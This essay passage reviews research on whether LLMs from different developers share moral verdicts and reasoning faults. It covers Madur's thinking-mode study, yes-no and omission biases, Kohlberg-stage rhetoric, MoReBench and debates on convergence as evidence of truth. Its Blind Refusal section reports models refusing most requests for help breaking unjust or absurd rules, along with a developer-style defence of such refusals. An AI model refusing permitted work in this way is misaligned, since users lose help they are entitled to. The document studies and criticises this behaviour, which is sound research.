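The clearest evidence on whether models from different developers agree comes from a test that asked the models for their own verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. For each scenario, each model said whether an act was permissible, three times with its reasoning mode off, or as low as the developer allowed, and three times with it on. The majority answer in each setting counted as the model's verdict.

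With reasoning off, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios, and at least one dissented on the other 21. Madur reports that on those 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, which implies that about 15 scenarios had a single dissenter and only six split three to two. Over all 100 scenarios, any two models gave the same verdict about 90 per cent of the time. Agreement on Madur's main measure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.78.

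The selection of scenarios probably accounts for some of this high agreement. Madur wrote them without an independent panel of ethicists, and many are reworded or slightly altered versions of others, leaving only about 70 underlying cases. The classic cases also appear in many textbooks and articles. When all five models answer that one may divert the trolley to save five people, and all five label their reasoning utilitarian, they may just be repeating the textbook answer. Madur makes this point and thinks such repetition is less likely for the disputed cases, where the literature is divided.

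The footbridge case was one of those. Only Gemini answered that pushing the man is permissible. Claude, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Qwen answered that it is not, which is also the view of most philosophers. On animal research, the scenario closest to the pig argument, every model except Qwen answered that the research is permissible. The models split by country on flag desecration and the sale of body parts. The three American models answered that both are permissible, and the two Chinese models answered that neither is. Two scenarios are far too few to establish a pattern, but these fit the suggestion that Chinese developers' models are the most likely to be independent of American ones.

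With reasoning switched on, the average number of agreeing pairs on the disputed scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. If reasoning made no difference, a change at least this large would occur about 2.6 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.026). This is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, so at least one was quite likely to pass by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.25 per cent, and Madur accepts that the result would not meet the corrected threshold.

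The way these scenarios were selected is another reason to doubt the rise in agreement. Madur grouped them together because the models had disagreed on them with reasoning off. Some of that disagreement must have come from close calls, so a second round of answers would tend to show less of it whether or not the models reasoned. For the same reason, some new disagreement should appear among the 79 unanimous scenarios, and in four of them one model did give a different answer from the rest. Over the whole set, the measure of agreement rose only from 0.78 to 0.79.

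With reasoning turned on, the models also differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude used an average of 33 tokens per scenario and Qwen used 2,639. So the test can't show whether long reflection would make models from different developers agree more.

### Where the developers' models differ

Other tests found much larger differences. Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench, released in spring 2026, tested models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI on 100 ethically difficult scenarios. According to *Frontier LLMs Split*, a summary of the results, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24 per cent of requests that would violate a duty such as honesty. For example, Claude refused when a company vice-president demanded confidential customer data. Grok carried out such requests most freely, Gemini was the easiest to steer with a prompt, and the GPT models tended to avoid moral reasoning. Tokenfeed's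 *AI Models Given Ethics Test* likewise describes Claude as the most rule-bound of the four.

Claude and GPT-5.5 gave especially similar verdicts in Madur's study, which looks hard to reconcile with this result. However, the two studies did not test all the same models, and they set different tasks. Madur asked the models to judge what somebody else might do, while Brady's scenarios included requests that the model itself had to carry out or refuse. A developer's policy has more influence on the second kind of answer. For example, Anthropic's constitution sets a considerably higher standard of honesty for Claude than ordinary human standards, so Claude may refuse to tell a lie that it would have judged permissible for a person. Models from different developers could therefore respond very differently to requests and still approve the same philosophical arguments.

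The Economist also found marked differences when it gave 25 models the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire on subjects such as religion, family and politics. This is good evidence that models from different developers do not all share the same outlook. It is weaker evidence that their methods differ, because people who reason in the same way often disagree about religion or politics when they start from different convictions.

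The size of such differences can depend on the prompt. The results of a May 2026 test of models' advice about charities and careers were later found to be sensitive to how the prompt was written. The verdicts in Madur's study were steadier. When two versions of a scenario differed only in wording, each model gave both the same verdict in at least nine pairs out of ten. But Madur always used the same instructions, which told the models to choose one of two verdicts and name an ethical framework. A user who asks for advice without such instructions might get a survey of the options from one model and a firm recommendation from another.

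Together, the tests suggest that models from different developers agree on moral verdicts more than philosophers would, at least when the question is abstract and the model must choose from fixed answers. It is less clear how far this extends to the rest of philosophy, because Freeborn's survey is the only test that asks recent models for their own answers in other areas.

### What a verdict leaves open

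A verdict also depends on things other than the reasoning standard behind it. Models that judge the pig argument could start with more or less confidence in its premises, perhaps because they have different information about what pigs can feel. The first row below is the original example, and the other two use new invented figures:

| Probability from the premises alone | Ratio for the intuition | Final probability | Verdict |
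|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 17% | reject |
| 96% | 20 | 55% | accept |
| 60% | 2 | 43% | reject |

The two models with a ratio of 20 apply the same standard but give opposite verdicts. A user who compared them would conclude that they reason differently and might trust them to check each other, but neither would notice if 20 were the wrong ratio. The model with a ratio of 2 rejects the argument only because it doubts the premises, yet a survey would record it as agreeing with the first model.

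Models' verdicts can also differ for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question's content. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured this tendency in moral questions. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an apparent bias of 0.91, where 0 is no bias, and most of it was tied to the word itself rather than to the order of the options. With reasoning on, the bias fell to 0.22. GPT-5.5 had almost none.

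Asking the models for their reasons may not avoid these problems. Madur asked each model which ethical framework it was using, and switching reasoning on changed this label more often than the verdict. For Claude, the label changed in 9 of 100 scenarios and the verdict in 1. For DeepSeek, the label changed in 19 and the verdict in 8. Models may therefore be attaching at least some of the labels to verdicts they would have given anyway. Madur advises against relying on the labels unless someone has checked them against the model's actual reasoning.

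Agreement between models also doesn't show that they share an error. The four models that refused to push the man off the footbridge are wrong only if pushing him is permissible. Philosophers haven't settled whether it is, so the models might all be right, and for good reasons.

The footbridge case hints at a difference in standards. Gemini's answers used the best overall outcome to justify both diverting the trolley and pushing the man. The other models' answers used the same justification for diverting the trolley, but rejected pushing the man on the ground that one must not use a person merely as a means. Gemini may give general principles more weight against intuitions about cases, or it may weigh intuitions just as the others do but have a weaker one about the footbridge. Researchers could test this by asking Gemini about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth for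 his organs, and then about a long series of cases in which the opposing intuition gets steadily stronger, to see where it gives up the principle.

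## Do they also share the same faults of reasoning?

Two models can both answer that the man should not be pushed off the footbridge, even if one gives a good argument and the other a bad one. To find out whether models share faults of reasoning, researchers need to examine the arguments as well as the verdicts, and they need a standard for judging an argument faulty.

For cross-checking, models from several developers share a fault when they depart from a defensible standard in the same way on the same questions. As with wrong answers, each model's fault rate doesn't show how often two models' faults coincide.

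Inconsistencies are the easiest faults to establish in philosophy, because you can find them without knowing the right answer. A model that gives opposite answers to the same question must be wrong at least once. Several of the studies below look for inconsistencies. But a model that applied the ratio of 20 to every argument would pass these tests, because it would be consistent.

### A preference for doing nothing

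*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' moral choices and advice with people's. In the first study, 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and to nine problems that set self-interest against the good of a group.

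In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this was true whether or not the action broke a moral rule, so the models weren't simply being strict about rules. Psychologists call this preference for inaction omission bias, and people have it too.

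In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas so that the same choice could be a "yes" or a "no". They found that most of the models, though not GPT-4o, leaned towards "no" either way, so their advice could flip with the wording. People showed no such tendency. Both biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

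The bias towards answering "no" is a fault by any standard. The preference for inaction is harder to judge, since many philosophers think doing harm is worse than allowing it and would accept some asymmetry between acting and not acting.

A fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. One had only pretraining, one was post-trained as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, was further trained on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases. This fits the earlier account of how ratings become habits of argument, and Maier told Dolan that training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour had induced the biases. But all three versions descend from one developer's model, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that post-training had the same effect at OpenAI and Anthropic.

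In these results, models from three developers were biased in the same direction on average, but that doesn't establish that they made errors on the same dilemmas. The models are also old. In the more recent tests above, GPT-5.5 had almost no yes-no bias, and Madur's five models nearly always kept their verdicts when only the wording changed.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a larger test of the preference for inaction. In one scenario, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend will do so only if the driver asks, and the question is whether to ask. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to intervene. A model that consistently favors ending the suffering should answer yes and then no, and one that consistently opposes killing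 the deer should answer no and then yes. A model that answers no both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it be killed in the second.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
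| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In all three model families with two sizes, the larger model defaulted to inaction less often. Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly erred in the opposite direction, so comparing it with GPT-4o mini would probably have revealed many of both models' faults.

Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that models from different developers tend to fall back on inaction in the same kind of scenario, one where moral theories conflict. The researchers had a language model answer 657 scenarios in the roles of a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 on which at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Across the eight models, the average rate of inaction was about 30 per cent on these scenarios and 12 per cent on a sample of the rejected ones. Every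 model had a higher rate on the scenarios that were kept, as did five others tested separately.

The rates in the table don't show whether the models err on the same scenarios more often than chance would predict. If Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o mini erred independently, for example, they would both choose inaction twice in about 54 of the 218 scenarios. The test also has a weakness that Cheung's second study avoided. Inaction is always the answer "no", so a model that merely favours that word would get the same score as one that prefers to do nothing.

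Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias with different prompts. When a model first stated a relevant moral principle and then applied it, inaction became less common on average, though acting both times became more common. When a model gave a tentative answer, argued against it and answered again, inaction became more common. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model already leaning towards inaction may use the extra reasoning to justify it. If so, a user who asks a model to argue against its own answer may get the same biased answer with a better justification.

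### Reasoning or rhetoric?

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas to examine how the models justify their choices. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz could save his dying wife by stealing a drug he can't afford. AI judges sorted the responses using Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, whose six stages run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying abstract principles.

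About half of human adults are at stage 4, where people appeal to law and social order, and about a fifth are at stages 5 and 6. Among the models' responses, 10 per cent were at stage 4 and 86 per cent at stages 5 and 6. Even an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral averaged stage 5.17. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this pattern "moral ventriloquism". They think post-training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally accompanies it.

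Talking about rights and dignity isn't a fault in itself. The study's main evidence of a fault is that some models justified a choice with principles from a high stage of Kohlberg's scale when the choice fitted a lower stage. The gap was widest in models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, and narrowest in DeepSeek R1 and a larger Alibaba model. However, Kohlberg classified people's reasons rather than their choices, and he thought people at any stage could defend either choice in the Heinz dilemma, so a model that gives a principled argument for obeying the law may be coherent.

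They also found that each model's stage hardly changed from one dilemma to the next, and concluded that the models weren't responding to the particular problem. But a stage describes an argument very coarsely. A good argument about a broken promise and a good argument about an overcrowded lifeboat could both count as stage 5 and have little else in common.

Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that their reading may be circular, because the highest stages resemble what post-training rewards, and the judge models were post-trained too. They are partly reassured by the close agreement between the three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3, whose average scores ranged only from 5.35 to 5.47. But the judges would also agree closely if all three had learned to give high scores to the same rhetoric. The published comparison between developers uses average stages and overall consistency scores,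 so it doesn't show whether two models gave the same bad justification in the same case.

Outright contradictions are better evidence of faulty reasoning. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked small open models from OpenAI, Mistral and Meta to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists. Each model answered three variants of a scenario. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78 per cent. Some of these rates must rest on very few comparisons, since each scenario yielded only three pairs. Models from all three developers may well contradict themselves, but similar rates of contradiction wouldn't mean they make the same mistakes. These models are also far weaker than the leading ones.

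### The case that models reason well

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) takes a more favourable view. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, and his collaborators grade the considerations and steps in a moral analysis instead of its verdict. Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: noticing the morally relevant facts, turning them into considerations, weighing the considerations, and making a recommendation that fits. The ratio of 20 is a fault in weighing the considerations.

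Zhu and Lazar reanalysed MoReBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote lists of criteria that a good answer should meet. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Strong models score only about 60 to 75 per cent, but Zhu and Lazar argue that much of the shortfall comes from the test. When they asked models to write the criteria themselves, lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84 to 89 per cent of what the philosophers' lists contained. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, points found only in a model's list outnumbered points found only in the philosophers' list by 2.26 to 1.

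Zhu and Lazar also thought that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific to meet MoReBench's own instructions. GPT-5.4 proposed more general wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals, and the two models changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 71 to 89 per cent. Zhu and Lazar conclude that models identify facts and weigh considerations at a level that "matches or exceeds expert human performance". If that is right, current models presumably also reason about moral questions better than the median person, at least on structured written dilemmas.

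The evidence is much stronger for the first two abilities than for weighing. An old 8-billion-parameter Llama model captured 86 per cent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its essays scored 54 per cent and Gemini's scored 72. Listing many considerations seems easier than arguing well with them. Zhu and Lazar say the present method cannot check whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given.

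The rewriting of the criteria could have hidden a shared fault. If models share a standard that undervalues some kind of consideration, GPT-5.4 and Gemini could have judged a demand for it too specific and softened it, raising every model's score. Every score did rise, by 17 to 21 points, but the same would happen if the philosophers had worded their criteria badly. Zhu and Lazar give this second explanation, with examples of criteria that bundle several demands together. A panel of philosophers who had no part in the original lists could check the changes.

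Kasat and colleagues are suspicious when models talk fluently about principles, while Zhu and Lazar give models credit for mentioning relevant considerations. Both could be partly right. A model responding to the pig argument could mention the animals' suffering, the patients' benefit and the contrary intuition, get credit for each, and still give the intuition far more weight than it deserves.

Zhu and Lazar report counts that allow a rough calculation of shared faults, though they didn't set out to measure them. Of the 4,581 rewritten criteria that reward a good point, Google's small Gemma 3 4B met 4,013 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B met 4,062. The two models met at least 3,780 of the same criteria, so they missed at least 286 of the same ones. If they had missed criteria independently at their individual rates, they would have missed only about 64 of the same ones. The correlation between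 their misses is therefore at least 0.46, and by the formula for the effective number of checkers, the two models count as at most 1.4 independent checkers.

This is the closest these studies come to an item-by-item comparison of faults, but it has several weaknesses. A single AI judge marked both models, so an unclear criterion or a mistake by the judge would usually count against both. Some points are also harder to think of than others, for people as well as for models. Leaving out a consideration is also a different fault from misjudging its weight. For the four highest-scoring models, each from a different developer, the paper gives only the number of criteria that all four met, 4,155 of 4,581, so it is unclear how many of the other 426 all four missed.

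### Refusing to help break bad rules

Lazar also co-wrote *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), which had a less flattering result. It tested whether models distinguish between rules that deserve obedience and rules that don't, using 1,290 invented requests for help in breaking a rule. In some, the rule was fair, and a good model should refuse. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. In one of these, a journalist under an authoritarian government wants to get round the censors.

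Gemini 3 Pro wrote the requests, and AI checks removed cases where a politically moderate person could reasonably defend the rule, or where the user's plan gave a separate reason to refuse, such as forgery. The researchers then sent the requests to models from seven families, including Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. GPT-5.4 classified the responses without being told which model had written each one.

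The models refused 75.4 per cent of requests that concerned a defective rule. They refused even when helping would not have required dangerous knowledge. In 57.5 per cent of cases they engaged with the reason the rule didn't deserve compliance, but they generally still declined to help. Pattison and colleagues conclude that the models' refusals are largely disconnected from their ability to reason about whether a rule is legitimate.

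A developer could reply that refusing is sensible, because the model has only one side's account and can't check it. The researchers tried to rule this out by including only cases where the description itself shows what is wrong with the rule. Even so, as in Brady's scenarios, a refusal may reflect the developer's policy, and the same model might criticise the rule quite well if asked to assess it. If a model never considers whether the rule is just, however, that is a fault of reasoning, and the model would show the same fault when reviewing another model's answer.

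All the families received the same requests, so the data would allow a case-by-case comparison, but the overall rate doesn't show whether the models refused the same requests. Seven models that each refused 75.4 per cent of requests would all refuse together about 14 per cent of the time if their refusals were independent, and 75.4 per cent of the time if they all objected to the same requests. The models don't always respond identically, since the paper shows one giving the journalist useful advice and another refusing the same request.

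### The same few arguments

Models can also all miss the same argument. For *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected public debates in which several people had written essays on the same question, with 1,039 essays from the New York Times feature Room for Debate and 448 from Boston Review. They then had five developers' models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax) write on the same questions. Another AI model extracted the arguments and judged which ones overlapped. It agreed with human annotators 93 per cent of the time on whether two main arguments substantially overlapped.

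In the New York Times debates, 65.3 per cent of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same, while others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences in what counts as clean, or how futile it is to try to control life's messiness.

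Even among essays with the same main argument, 41 per cent of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. People more often used a specific case or a concrete remedy, while models more often used abstract concepts and hedged generalities.

Two features of the method probably exaggerate the contrast. The researchers reduced each model's several essays to one representative main argument, which hides any variety within a model. Editors also invited the human writers, presumably in part because they would say different things. In a more even test, Kim, Chang and colleagues told each model to make its essays as different as possible. The five models together then produced 73.9 per cent of the human writers' distinct main arguments. They produced nearly all of the arguments that several people had made, but missed about a third of those that only one person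 had made.

This study does compare developers item by item, checking which arguments all five models make or miss in the same debate. But the researchers emphasise that it measures variety rather than quality, and an argument that only one person made may be original or just odd. People also missed each other's arguments, and nobody tested whether five more groups of human writers would have found more than the five models did. The result is evidence of a shared fault only if some of the missing arguments are good ones that a careful thinker should have considered.

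The paper also tested six automatic evaluators, including two trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, though for one evaluator the difference among human essays could have been due to chance. If developers use similar evaluators in post-training, they will reward their models for making the usual argument. A reviewer with the same preference would also be unlikely to criticise an essay for omitting an unusual objection.

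### What expert marks would add

To find out whether rival models share a method error, researchers would need philosophers to grade each step of several models' arguments about the same cases, and then check which faults the models have in common. MoReBench comes closest among these collections, because philosophers wrote its criteria and many models have answered the same dilemmas. But an AI judge grades the responses, and the criteria mostly reward a response for what it includes. None of the studies described here has experts grade how much weight each model gives to an intuition or an objection.

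For the pig argument, such a collection would need to record whether each model identified the premise it rejected, what reason it gave for trusting the contrary intuition, and whether that reason was any good. The last judgment would depend on the philosopher's own standard. If several philosophers of different schools marked each argument, researchers could at least separate the faults they all recognise, such as rejecting a conclusion without naming a false premise, from those that only one school recognises. They could then count how often models from different developers commit the agreed faults on the same argument, and compare that with the number expected if the models erred independently. Researchers would need fewer such judgments if they planted known errors in the arguments.

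## Is convergence among models evidence of truth or of a shared source?

When models from different developers agree about a philosophical question, they may have found the right answer, or they may have learned the same answer from the same people. Both could be true, since those people may have been right. A user who wants to rely on the agreement has to judge how likely the models would have been to agree if the answer were wrong.

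### The case for trusting convergence

Bentham's Bulldog argues that convergence is evidence of truth as part of a plan to train AI philosophers in stages. Human philosophers would mark the first generation of AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the improved AIs would mark the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being better at recognising good philosophy than at producing it. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to match it. Developers could use several different AIs as markers and compare their views. If the AIs were getting at the truth, their views should converge, so people could trust them on the subjects where they did.

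This is more careful than trusting whatever most models say. Models that disagree about some subjects are evidently not copies of each other. Thinkers with different starting points could go wrong in many ways, so their agreement is some evidence that they have found what may be the only right answer. The essay compares philosophy to biology, where sufficiently competent people can see that the theory of evolution is true. It also predicts that superintelligent AIs will lack some human biases, such as our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. Convergence would be most convincing among AIs trained to reason in different ways, as in a proposal by Carl Shulman that the essay endorses.

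Bentham's Bulldog doesn't claim that convergence is guaranteed. The ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case successive generations of AIs could diverge.

Research on the inner workings of models might seem to support the argument. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two models represent things alike if they place the same items close together, for example by both putting "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "teapot". Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the representations in different models are converging. As vision models and language models get larger, the distances between items in their representations become more similar, although one kind learns from images and the other from text. They suggest that models are approaching a shared statistical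 model of reality. If so, rival models may agree because they are learning about the same world.

Later tests complicate this account. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On a standard measure of similarity, trained models scored 0.612, while untrained models with random settings scored 0.864. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' common design, and training made them less alike. The paper suggests that models represent their input in similar ways but reason about it differently, much as mammals share early visual processing but differ in how they plan and act. It doesn't treat its results as a refutation of the earlier account. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity depends partly on the data used for the comparison, and that researchers disagree about what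 the representations are converging towards. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds.

According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), measures of similarity can't establish what a representation is about, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. If every model has an internal pattern that appears whenever a text describes something cruel, the pattern could represent cruelty or it could represent what people call cruel. The two nearly always occur together in the training text, so comparing the models won't show which one the pattern represents.

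The paper also offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on the structure that generates their observations. A language model's observations are text, and text about ethics comes from people arguing about ethics. So the structure that models converge on could be that of human opinion. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, asks whether convergence on similar representations of moral concepts would imply anything about what grounds those concepts, and leaves the question open.

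### When agreement supports a claim

The reply to the convergence argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. An observation supports a claim only so far as it would have been less likely if the claim were false.
2. Rival models learn from overlapping text and from the judgments of similar people, and these sources teach them reasoning standards as well as facts.
3. On some questions, the shared standards determine the models' answers, and nothing else would have corrected those answers if they were wrong.
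4. So on those questions, the models would probably have agreed even if the claim were false.
5. So on those questions, their agreement gives the claim little support.

Suppose the probability that five models all accept a claim is 0.90 if the claim is true and 0.85 if it is false. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.90 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.06, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to about 51 per cent. If the probability that they all accept a false claim were only 0.05, their agreement would multiply the odds by 18 and raise the probability from 50 to about 95 per cent.

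The first premise follows from Bayes' rule, while the second is partly an inference. The third is the most disputed, because someone who expects models to get better at philosophy as their general ability improves will also expect capable models to question the standards they learned. The conclusion is only that other models add little to one good model's answer. The claim could still be true, and that one answer could still have value.

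When models agree on one subject, their disagreement on others doesn't make that agreement much stronger evidence of truth. Two students may repeat a mistake their teacher taught them even if they disagree about everything the teacher never mentioned.

A philosopher might object to the first premise because basic moral principles, if true, couldn't have been false, so it makes no sense to ask what models would have said if they were. But a prime number couldn't have failed to be prime either, and a program's output "prime" is still evidence that a number is prime if the program rarely gives that output for numbers that aren't. One can likewise ask how often the models' shared standards lead them to accept false moral principles, although there is no agreed list of false principles to test them on.

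### Results that only look robust

Scientists face a similar problem when several methods give the same result. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. If three derivations each have a one-in-ten chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. A single argument with ten steps, each with the same chance of failing, succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. A result with several independent derivations is therefore more secure than its strongest derivation alone would make it. But if the derivations are not independent, the result only appears robust.

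Wimsatt's main example is group selection, in which evolution favours some groups over others, rather than some individuals over others. Many biologists had modelled this mathematically, and almost all of their models implied that it would rarely matter. Then the biologist Michael Wade tested it on flour beetles and found that it could overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction.

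Wade went back to twelve of the mathematical models and found five widely shared assumptions, all false and all unfavourable to group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One assumption was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, although differences in reproduction have a much greater effect on selection. Some of the biologists who made these assumptions were sympathetic to group selection, so hostility to the idea doesn't explain the bias. Wimsatt blames a habit of thinking of groups as mere collections of individuals, along with simplifying methods that hid its effects.

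The twelve models came from different researchers with different sympathies, and most of their other assumptions differed. Someone choosing AI models to check each other might look for the same signs of independence. Wade had a reason to look for shared assumptions because his beetle experiments contradicted the models, but philosophers have no comparable experiments.

Wimsatt also warns that methods can hide each other's biases. For example, a model might give strong intuitions too much weight and also tend to report what most people think. When it surveys opinion on the pig argument, it finds that many people have the intuition, which seems to justify the weight the model gave it.

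Philosophers of science have since tried to explain what kind of independence matters. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that it isn't enough for methods to rest on different materials, assumptions or theories. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, thinks that statistical independence isn't the right kind either. On his eliminative approach, roughly, a new method helps by ruling out a rival explanation of the result. Harris (2025) examines the limits of this approach for scientific models in *Robustness Reexamined*. Applied to AI, Schupbach's approach implies that agreement from a second developer's model helps rule out a quirk of the first developer's training, but agreement from a tenth model that learned from the same kinds of people doesn't rule out a shared standard.

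### Evolution and moral agreement

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about agreement among people. Across many times and cultures, people have thought that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that good treatment deserves good treatment in return, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish the person who did it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution explains this agreement, because creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left fewer descendants. She points out that chimpanzees also seem to feel that favours should be returned. She grants that culture and rational reflection have shaped our values too, and that parts of the evolutionary account are speculative.

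Street argues against realism about value, the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. She argues that realists can't explain how these truths are related to the evolutionary pressures on our judgments. If they are unrelated, it would take remarkable luck for evolution to have pushed us towards the truths, and most of our judgments are probably mistaken. Realists can instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths, but Street rejects this as bad science. Caring for one's children leads to more surviving descendants whether or not it is objectively right, so we don't need the truths to explain why we value it. She concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes, not that our values are mistaken.

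Enoch (2010) gives the main realist reply in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*. He accepts that realists must explain why our moral beliefs match independent moral truths, and proposes a "pre-established harmony", in which a third factor connects the two. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Evolution gave us moral beliefs that favour survival, so those beliefs tend to be true, even though the moral truths never caused them.

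Critics object that this explanation assumes that survival is good, when the question is whether we can trust such value judgments at all. A realist can answer that nobody can defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on observation either. *Debunking Debunking's Debunkers*, which defends Street, discusses the philosopher Vavova's related objection that arguments like Street's work only if they lead to scepticism about everything.

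### How far the parallel holds for models

Like evolution, post-training can favour a belief whether or not it is true. It rewards answers that raters approve of, so one can explain why several models reject the pig argument without assuming that they are right to. A counterpart to Enoch's reply is that if raters reward careful arguments, and careful arguments tend to lead to the truth, then training pushes models towards the truth even though nobody checks the answers against it. This is plausible if a careful argument is one without slips. But if raters think that careful reasoning involves a ratio of 20, the reply assumes what is in dispute, as critics say Enoch's does.

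The parallel fails because models learn from people who have already reflected on their intuitions. Evolution had no access to moral arguments, whereas the training text contains thousands of them, including Street's. It also contains its writers' fallacies and prejudices. Lazar wonders why models learn good moral reasoning from text that includes so much obviously bad reasoning. He suspects that pretraining gives a model billions of possible characters and that post-training brings out one of them. If raters select that character, models will tend to lose the bad reasoning that raters can recognise but keep any that raters share. Agreement among models would then mostly reflect agreement among people. If people have got the answer right, the models will be right too, but their agreement won't be independent evidence for it.

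Another difference is that Street's dilemma threatens only realists, whereas models could share errors whichever view of morality is correct. Suppose moral truths are facts about what people would value after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs would find such truths more easily, because one can check what people would care about in other circumstances. But most text records what people thought without ideal reflection, so models that learned from it could all misjudge what people would value after such reflection.

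A developer can train a model on different text or with different raters and see whether its answer changes, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution under different pressures. The claim that models would have agreed even if their training had differed is therefore partly testable.

### Can models correct what they were taught?

A more hopeful answer to Lazar's question draws on a 2024 suggestion by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that "all the true things are connected in the world", whereas lies don't fit with everything else. A model could in principle use these connections to correct mistakes in its training data. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) doubts that this works in ethics and politics.

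Checking claims against one another works well in geography. A model that has read that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris, and can reject a text that contradicts this. Queloz also imagines a detective whose witnesses have agreed on a consistent set of lies. The lies will probably contradict something the detective has established by other means, and the detective can then reconsider everything those witnesses said. If ethics worked like this, two models could learn different mistakes, correct them, and arrive at the same truths, so their convergence would be strong evidence of truth.

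Queloz's doubts come from value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values, that these can conflict, and that no common unit or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Truths about values therefore need not form a consistent whole. For example, someone may be right that honesty requires telling a friend an unwelcome truth, and also right that kindness requires saying nothing. Choosing kindness doesn't show that they were wrong about what honesty requires, and they may reasonably regret staying silent.

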